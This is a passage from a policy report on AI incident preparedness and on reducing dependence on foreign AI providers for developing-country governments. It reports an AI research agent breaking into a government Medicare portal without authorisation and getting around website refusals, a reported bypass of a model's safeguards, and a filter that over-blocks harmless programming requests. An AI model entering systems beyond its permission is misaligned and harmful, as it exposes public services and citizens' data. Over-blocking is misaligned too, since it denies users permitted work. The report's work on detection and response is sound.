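The first step is to compile a contact list, because it costs little and every later step uses it. The government needs the security team's number at each AI developer and cloud provider it depends on. It must also give them an address and a telephone number that someone in its CSIRT answers at any hour, which most low-income countries would first have to set up. Five people can share a duty phone, each keeping it one week in five. If a caller claims to be from OpenAI, the duty officer calls back on the number in the list, which exposes most hoaxes. Twice a year, somebody should send a test message to every contact and delete those who don't answer.

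The list should also cover the government itself. Services Australia rated the Medicare incident as "low" in impact, and the AI Safety Institute heard of it only after nine days. Under a simple rule, any report of an AI agent inside a government system would reach the head of the CSIRT the same day, whatever its impact rating.

Responders also need the authority to disconnect a system. Services Australia's executives discussed the effects of taking the portal offline before agreeing to do so, about four days after staff had seen the email. A written order can settle most questions about this authority in advance. It might let the CSIRT's duty officer disconnect any system on a list for 72 hours without a minister's consent, but exclude systems that keep patients alive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises large organisations to make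 one named executive accountable for AI risks, and to accept that internet-facing services will sometimes be down briefly for urgent repairs. Several Australian government websites went offline for such repairs in October, after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

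The order should depend on how much disruption each shutdown would cause. A statistics portal can go offline at the first credible warning, because researchers can wait a week for their figures. Customs is harder to shut down, as Costa Rica's losses show. Suppose repairing a flaw in the customs system would close it for one day, while a successful attack would close it for twenty. If the repair would prevent the attack, it reduces the average time customs is closed whenever the chance of a successful attack is above 5%. An official can work out this threshold for the ten most important systems in an afternoon, which is much easier to do in advance than on the night of a warning.

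Third, the government needs agreements to share evidence. An agreement with a developer could require it to preserve the agent's records and hand over times, commands and files within two days. In the Medicare case, officials were still arranging a call with OpenAI's security team for 22 September, twelve days after the company's email. Ministries should also keep their own logs for at least six months, and ask their cloud providers to do the same, so that they can check what a developer tells them. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia searched its logs to check that the agent had done no more than the company reported. A ministry that deletes its logs after 60 days could not have checked, because the break-in was 83 days old.

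A government may have no legal power to demand such evidence. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that even Services Australia could not compel outside organisations to share information about breaches that exposed its customers' credentials. A small state could write a duty to share evidence into its purchase contracts, alongside the duty to warn. But OpenAI's agent was not working for Services Australia, so a purchase contract with OpenAI might not have covered the incident. The contract has to mention the company's own research and tests as well as the product the ministry bought.

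The agreement should also say who may announce an incident and when. Services Australia's head of information security wanted OpenAI to announce nothing unless both sides agreed. Such a rule can protect an investigation, but without a time limit it can keep other countries from learning that they should check their own portals. Someone must also be responsible for reporting incidents to the police. Australia's federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

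The fourth step is to retain outside forensic specialists before an attack, so that the ministry doesn't have to negotiate fees, confidentiality and access while its computers are down. The contract can guarantee remote help within, say, four hours and a person on site within three days. At an illustrative $15,000 a year, the retainer would use about half the reserve in the five-person team's budget. A neighbour's CSIRT can help if the contractor is busy. The ministry should open accounts and sign confidentiality forms for both in advance.

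Fifth, the ministry has to test its backups. Ransomware can lock a backup that is connected to the same network, so at least one copy should be offline. The ministry also has to know, before an attack, how long restoring its data would take. Copying 20 terabytes of tax records takes about two days over a connection of one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a tenth of that speed. A simpler remedy for payroll may be for the central bank to agree to repeat last month's salary payments whenever the ministry's system is down.

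Money alone doesn't ensure that an agency is ready. In 2024 Australia's national audit office found Services Australia's arrangements for recovering from cyber incidents only partly effective. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that the auditors concluded the agency was not well placed to keep operating after a major breach. *How to Act Now to Prepare for Frontier AI*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, tells organisations to review their incident, business continuity and disaster plans, but a review on paper would not reveal that restoring systems takes 18 days.

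The last step is a yearly exercise with partners. Cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, recommend testing response plans and training teams in advance, according to Cyber Daily. The exercise can follow the Medicare case. On a Friday evening, the organiser sends a short email in a developer's name to a public government address and starts a timer. The team records when it reads the message, confirms it with the developer, disconnects a test system, restores it from backup and informs the minister. Services Australia took more than five and a half days from the email to disconnection, so a small team has a realistic chance of responding faster than a rich agency did.

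The developer, the cloud provider and the neighbouring country's CSIRT should each have someone available by telephone during the exercise. If a company won't spare anyone for a planned exercise, it may not help in an emergency either. The ministry should also run part of the exercise without help from any foreign partner, since in a large attack they may all be helping someone else.

### Common forms for reporting AI incidents

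Each country sees only its own incidents. To make reports comparable, the OECD published a common framework in February 2025, with 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the harm it caused and the kind of AI system involved. Countries can adopt the criteria without changing their laws. For the Medicare case, an official would record that an internal research agent accessed a government server without authorisation, with no known loss of personal data. If Kenya and Chile used the same fields, an analyst could count how often agents get around a website's refusals.

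Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, told the New Delhi panel in February that the next stage was to share more information on near misses as well as failures, according to Digital Watch. The agent's failed attempt on the first Australian health agency was a near miss. It did no harm, so ordinary breach rules might not cover it, but health agencies elsewhere would want to know about it. The framework, however, creates no duty to report. A detailed form is also too slow for an emergency, so a CSIRT needs a telephone call first and the form later.

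The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February, Cormann counted reports from 25 organisations on how they apply the code. An official can use one of these reports to prepare questions for a contract, though not to learn about recent incidents. For example, if a company writes that it informs affected parties promptly, the ministry can ask how many days that means.

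Companies also have their own rules. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. The Medicare case did not appear to be among them, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It makes sense not to publish a flaw while the server is still open to attack, but that doesn't justify a delay in privately telling the server's owner, who can't fix the flaw without knowing about it.

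Governments can also be slow to report incidents. iTnews reports that Services Australia took 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches over seven years. A reporting deadline should therefore apply to ministries too.

### An international response centre

Cormann thinks the common framework could lead to a response centre that would coordinate alerts between governments and AI companies. Companies would not face commercial or legal penalties for reporting in good faith. The UN technology envoy has proposed a reporting arrangement between countries that would serve a similar purpose.

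Small states would gain most from having the centre relay messages between countries and companies. If 100 countries and ten companies each had to keep a working contact for every counterpart, they would need to maintain 1,000 connections. With the centre, they would need 110, one for each country and company. A duty officer in Banjul would also have less reason to suspect a hoax if a warning came from an address she knew. And the centre could notice that agents from one company had broken into the same kind of portal in four countries, a pattern none of the four could see alone.

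The promise of no penalties is the hardest part. Without it, lawyers may advise a company to wait until it knows everything before reporting, which is close to what OpenAI did. But Australia's review also raised a possible new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, and a blanket amnesty would defeat that. It would be better to bar prosecutors from using a company's report against it, but let them build a case from other evidence, such as the victim's logs. The Australian review points in this direction, since it recommends that the government explore protections for those who disclose incidents.

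The need for secrecy is another obstacle, because a member government's spies could use an alert about an unrepaired flaw against its neighbours. The centre could avoid this by sending the details only to the owner of the affected system and telling other members after the repair. That would protect the first victim, but other countries using the same software would not know about the flaw until then, so they would need at least a warning without details.

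It is also unclear who would run the centre. The OECD has the reporting framework, but its members are mostly rich countries. The UN includes nearly every country, but the White House's objection to slow international institutions would apply to it, which matters because many of the companies that would have to send reports are American. Digital Watch lists the centre's legal authority and governance among the questions the panel left open.

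A centre also could not pass on incidents that nobody had reported to it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare break-in, and a centre would not have shortened that delay. Victims will usually be the first to report attacks by criminals who use AI, and the existing networks of CSIRTs already handle those reports. The case for a new body is therefore strongest for incidents that only a developer can see.

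A few developers and twenty willing CSIRTs could run a one-year trial without a treaty. They could share one list of duty phone numbers and one short incident form, perhaps through a regional incident network that already has staff. The organisers could send every member a test message one Sunday night and publish how many answered by morning.

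## Limiting dependence on foreign companies and governments

A ministry can lose access to a foreign AI service even without an attack, because the provider has to obey its own government. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide, including countries that had worked closely with the company.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing.

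According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. A law firm's briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

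The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces their concern to a report by Amazon researchers. Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* instead reports that officials acted after finding that a South Korean telecommunications company, which they believed had ties to China, had access to Mythos. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* attributes the bypass to a Chinese group. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report, so it probably knows best who found the bypass, but it would have little reason to publicise a complaint about one of its customers.

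According to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*, the company had already refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply chain risk. It is unclear whether that dispute influenced the order.

Anthropic objected to the order, saying that weaker models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything shown in the report, and that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but objected to how the government issued this order and wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Anthropic was defending its own product. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the American testing institute, later examined Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily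 strong.

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, more than 100 according to a Reuters report cited by Mint. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. Foreign partners in Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 at that point.

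Fable 5 also returned with a new filter, which blocks harmless programming requests more often than the old one did. A ministry that had tested the model in its first three days would have had to test it again in July. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and its threat reports before publication, but announced no such promises to other governments.

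### What an 18-day suspension means for a service

The order was in force for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. News accounts round this to two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) or about three (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Users were without Fable 5 for 18 to 19 days, depending on what time their access returned on 1 July.

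Suppliers usually state reliability as availability, the share of the year in which a service works:

Availability = 1 − (days lost ÷ 365)

Losing 18 days of service reduces availability for the year to 95.1%, and losing 19 reduces it to 94.8%. A contract that promises 99.9% availability allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. The suspension lasted at least 432 hours, about 49 times as long. Even if nothing else went wrong for five years, availability over the whole period would be only 99.0%.

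These percentages don't account for timing. Suppose a tax office's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day, each of which would take a clerk six minutes. Replacing the chatbot would take 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 extra clerks. The office might manage without the extra clerks in a quiet month, but not in the weeks before the filing deadline.

Foreign users of the restricted model waited longer. Some press reports suggest that India's CERT-In had Mythos before the order. If it did, and regained access only on 1 October, it was without the model for 111 days, which would put availability for the year at about 70%.

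The damage in June was probably small, because few institutions had had time to become dependent on such new models. But some users noticed immediately. TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI* describes Siglia, a South African start-up whose co-founder spent that Friday deploying bots that ran on Fable 5. On Sunday morning he found that all 275 of the company's bots had stopped. The older Opus 4.8 was still available, so automatically resending failed requests to it might have kept some of the bots working.

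Indian security companies described a greater loss. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes Neehar Pathare, the head of one such company, as saying that repairs that had come down to hours would again take weeks. That is hard to believe, because Indian firms had used the tools for a few weeks at most and some were still designing systems around them. Pankit Desai, who runs another company, told Das and Aryan that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback. The same order would do more harm a few years later, once ministries had built services on such a model.

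### How other governments reacted

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). France's minister for European affairs, Benjamin Haddad, said Europe could not remain an open market that depends on technology designed, financed and controlled elsewhere (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*).

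A senior Indian official told Das and Aryan that the government would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. The government also began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Proposals in the public debate went further, and *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) mentions calls for a fund of $5 billion a year. African governments had no part in the dispute and read about it in the news on Monday morning, according to the Atlantic Council.

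These protests may have had no effect. Anthropic attributes the return of its models to its work with American officials and with companies such as Amazon, and does not mention pressure from abroad.

European researchers disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder quotes Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, who wanted an "Airbus moment", a large joint investment in models, chips and computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build competing models and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Most European businesses still seem to put performance ahead of sovereignty, according to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. If experts doubt that the EU can build its own frontier model, a low-income country should plan to use one built elsewhere.

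### What the remedies cost

Before paying for any remedy, a ministry should ask which of its services could stop for 18 days without serious harm, as a tool that drafts speeches could. For the other services, the table compares five remedies, using a tax chatbot in English and Swahili as the example. The costs are illustrative and use the salaries in the earlier team budget and the chip prices that Dias collected.

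| Remedy | Cost to one country | Staff | Capability lost during a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity and exit clauses | $1,400 once | 10 days of a lawyer's time | All of it, unless the ministry has something to switch to |
| Second supplier from another country | $6,000 a year, plus charges for use | 20 days of engineering, 17 of testing | Little, if the second model is nearly as good |
| Open-weight model kept ready | $15,000 a year, plus $38,000 if it needs powerful chips for 18 days | 40 days of engineering, 17 of testing | Several months of progress |
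| Regionally shared computing | $77,000 a year for one of ten members | Part of an engineer's time | As for an open-weight model, with a possible queue |
| Jointly built model | $20 million for a 0.1% share | Researchers for many years | Everything until the model is finished, and probably some after that |

**Contract clauses** are the cheapest way to limit the losses from a cut-off, though no supplier can promise to defy its own government. A contract could require the supplier to return the ministry's data in a common format within ten days, charge nothing for days without service, and let the ministry move to another of the supplier's models without a new tender. Mondaq's *Government Restrictions On Access To AI*, a legal commentary for South African organisations, suggests that boards ask whether they can move critical work to another platform and how they would test the move. Greenberg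 Traurig adds that an organisation must first find every program that calls the suspended model, including those that switch to the newest version automatically.

Requiring the company to run its models on computers inside the country, as some governments would rather do, protects less than it seems to. American export controls generally follow the technology and the company, according to the Atlantic Council, so an order can apply to an American firm's servers in Nairobi. A data centre can also bring new commitments. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, but the project stalled when the government did not promise to buy as much computing as they wanted, according to iAfrica's *Africa's Four Biggest Tech Economies Admit Heavy Dependence on US Big Tech*.

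**A second supplier** helps most if it answers to a different government. In the same month as the Anthropic order, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of an 18-day cut-off in any year. If one government controls both and suspends them together, the ministry has a 1 in 20 chance each year of losing both at once. If the cut-offs are independent, that chance falls to about 1 in 4,000, because both would happen in the same year only 1 time in 400 and would then overlap only about one time in ten. The true risk is higher because a crisis between the United States and China could lead both to impose controls in the same week.

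The second supplier will often be Chinese. The Atlantic Council warns of content controls that serve the Chinese state, cites past allegations of hidden access to infrastructure, and considers this a choice between two foreign dependencies. Using both suppliers still leaves the ministry dependent on foreign companies, but it is safer than relying on one if the two seldom fail together. The ministry can also limit what it sends to the second supplier. It could send general questions about filing deadlines, which reveal little, but it should probably not send taxpayers' records to either supplier.

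**An open-weight model** is the only remedy on the list that a foreign government can't switch off once the ministry has a copy. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) recommends that African countries rent the most advanced models where they help, but own the parts that public services can't do without, which Vota thinks include small models that run on local devices.

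The ministry has to download the model in advance, and it needs computers to run it. TechCentral points out that advanced chips are hard to buy because American laboratories take so much of the supply. Dias's rental prices come from Google's cloud, which an American order could also apply to, so a government that fears such an order would need chips at home or in a third country. There may be no better open model to switch to in a few years. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen told German journalists that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open models.

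**Shared computing**, such as the ASEAN facility or the World Bank's planned initiative, spreads the cost of those chips. In the table, ten countries split the $768,000 annual cost of a powerful set. Sharing works well for tests, which countries can schedule for different weeks, but less well in an emergency, because ten tax offices that lose the same supplier will all need the chips at once. The members would have to agree beforehand whose services run first, and perhaps limit each country to one service.

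**A jointly built model** would reduce dependence the most, but it would also cost by far the most. Researchers at Oxford have published a blueprint for multinational development of advanced AI. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that experts think India would need to invest tens of billions of dollars over several years to close its gap in computing. If a joint model cost $20 billion, a country with a 0.1% share would pay $20 million, as much as the five-person team costs in 65 years, and would have little say in how the model worked.

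Money may not be enough either. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said the French company Mistral had fallen far behind in two years and that Europe lacked large data centres and power stations. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, said he would not ask his government for tens of billions because the money had far better uses. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) reports that he wants Indian organisations to adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese.

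For most developing countries, good contract clauses and one tested backup model seem to be the best value. Testing the backup matters as much as having it. Once a year, for example, a tax office could switch off its main supplier's model for a day without warning staff and count how many questions the backup answers correctly.

### Whose interests a partnership serves

Many critics in developing countries would object to close partnerships even if nobody ever cut off access to a model. Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies that describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty, iAfrica reports. South Africa reached the same conclusion in a draft policy, but withdrew it in April because AI tools that officials had used to help write it had invented citations.

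One complaint is that the foreign partner decides what the partnership is for. *Africa Must Build Data Sovereignty and Cultural Protection Now* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that leaders of two South African universities have warned of a "Digital Berlin Conference", a reference to the 1884–85 meeting at which European powers set rules for dividing Africa among themselves. In a milder example, Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the joint AI tests, but other institutes ran the models.

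Rachel Adams, the founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, offers what is probably the best reply. She says African digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains" but can mean better purchasing rules, tighter control over sensitive data, local skills and clear accountability for foreign providers. A government can write down its own priorities before it meets a company. If payroll is first on the list and the company only wants to discuss chatbots for schools, officials know early that it is the wrong partner for payroll. This works less well for a country that only one company has approached, because it may have to accept what that company offers or get nothing.

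Critics also argue that data and skilled people leave while little comes back. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia recently rejected health data agreements linked to the United States that would have moved citizens' records abroad. Some governments now prefer to store data at home and process it abroad. But Vota notes that an American law lets the authorities demand data from American companies wherever their servers are. Local ownership of data centres may not be enough either. Tay PeiChin of the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, described North African countries that built data centres, then hired outside firms to run them and risked being unable to change provider.

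These are strong reasons to refuse a particular agreement, but weaker reasons to refuse security cooperation, most of which needs no citizens' data. A foreign partner can warn a country about a flaw without receiving such data, and testers can attack a copy of the payroll that contains only invented employees. The three refusals also suggest that states with little money can still turn down agreements.

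Losing talent is a harder problem, because a company that trains a ministry's best engineer may then hire her. But engineers also leave countries without partnerships, so refusing a partnership would not keep them at home. A government could ask the company not to recruit from the ministry's team for two years, though this would be unfair to the engineers unless the ministry also paid them better.

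Some also suspect that foreign advice leads countries to use the adviser's own products. Ayantola Alayange, a researcher at Adams's centre, argues that the training in Anthropic's partnership with Rwanda looks generous but shifts the cost of getting people to adopt the company's technology onto others. Even projects meant to be independent can depend on foreign companies. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute says that several open-source African AI initiatives receive grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud.

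The adviser's product may still be the best one available. A ministry can separate the advice from the sale by barring any company that helps write the requirements from bidding for the contract. If it needs both the company's advice and its product, it can ask a university or a neighbouring government to compare the product with two others on the ministry's own test questions. Rwanda could run a similar check by giving officials who took the training a rival product for a month and seeing whether they can still use their new skills.

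### Is collaboration with the frontier "the only way"?

The June suspension raises a problem for Kim's advice. British testers had helped Anthropic probe Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and India had joined Glasswing only weeks before the suspension, but neither partnership prevented the loss of access to the models. Earlier cooperation still had lasting benefits, because the flaws partners had patched stayed fixed and engineers who had learned to find them could keep working with other models.

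Kim makes the stronger claim that the alternatives add too little to matter. This section examines whether three of them would replace collaboration with advanced countries and companies or only get a country better terms.

**Cooperation among developing countries** already removes some of their dependence on advanced countries and companies. If criminals attack a ministry in Lomé, the CSIRT there can warn its counterpart in Accra the same day without going through a US company. Neighbours can also share translators, model contracts and test questions in languages spoken on both sides of a border. But they can't warn one another about a flaw that has been found only with an unreleased model, because none of them has access to that model.

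Cooperation on access to models is mainly a way to bargain. The Atlantic Council argues that African states should negotiate as a bloc, through the African Union or a smaller regional body, because a country negotiating alone is in a weak position. According to the think tank, the US treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and American companies sold weakened security products abroad. EU members acted together and won looser rules for themselves first, while African states benefited later without having shaped the outcome. The think tank considers a common position the most urgent remedy because shared African computing and models could take five to ten years to build.

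The weak point of acting as a bloc is speed, as the Atlantic Council concedes. The June suspension lasted 18 days, while ASEAN had not formally established its AI safety network nine months after its leaders agreed to it. A bloc that starts drafting its position when the next order arrives will probably finish after the order has ended. It would have to agree in advance on a short request, such as letting hospitals and incident response teams keep their access for 30 days after any suspension begins. Fifty-four African states endorsed a declaration on AI in April 2025, so agreement on a text is possible, though a general declaration is much easier to sign than a demand to the US government.

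**Open-weight models** could replace frontier companies for much everyday work, including most public chatbots and routine checks of a ministry's own code. But a country that uses only open-weight models gets a new capability at the same time as attackers who use the same models. In the earlier formula for exposed time, A + P − L, A then equals L, so the exposed time is P, the time the country needs to patch. A country that needs six months to patch would be exposed for six months, or for two if a partner supplied the capability four months earlier.

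That advantage matters most for software that no large vendor maintains, such as an old customs system. For widely used software, the country also benefits from the vendors' own access to frontier models, so open models alone don't explain how it keeps up. Open models also come mostly from foreign companies, which no longer control the copies they have released but can still decide whether to release the next model.

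**Conditional market access** would use countries' buying power to influence developers. Donahoe told the New Delhi panel that middle powers could use market leverage in this way. In one version, a group of these countries would admit a frontier model to their markets only after it passed an agreed safety test. The group would publish the test, and a shared laboratory would run it before the model's release. A company that refused the test could not sell the model to governments, banks or hospitals in any member country.

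Whether a company would agree to a country's requirements depends on the size of the market. India accounts for 5.8% of use of Anthropic's Claude.ai, second only to the United States, according to Deccan Herald, though use is an imperfect measure of revenue because many users pay little or nothing. A group of small states would have to keep the cost of compliance low. Suppose 20 countries together bring a company $10 million a year, and each test costs it $2 million. The company would leave if every country required its own test, at a total cost of $40 million, but staying would be worth it if all 20 accepted a single shared test.

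The ban poses two serious difficulties. The first is retaliation, such as the tariff threats made over the EU's AI Act. Limiting the ban to government purchases would make it easier to defend, because any customer may refuse a product it has not tested. The second is that the ban would hurt the group's own hospitals and banks if the company withdraws, so they would need a substitute ready before the group could make a credible threat. An open-weight model could be that substitute, though the group would have to test it too.

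Market access gives the group no leverage over the American government, which made the June decision against Anthropic's wishes. To influence Washington, the group would have to use trade policy as a threat, as Röttger proposes for Europe, and few developing countries could do that alone.

Conditional access also can't replace collaboration, because the laboratory needs companies to hand over their models and explain how they work, but it could make that collaboration less dependent on their goodwill. If The Gambia joined a group that included India or Nigeria, for example, it could have questions in Wolof added to a test that companies already had to take.
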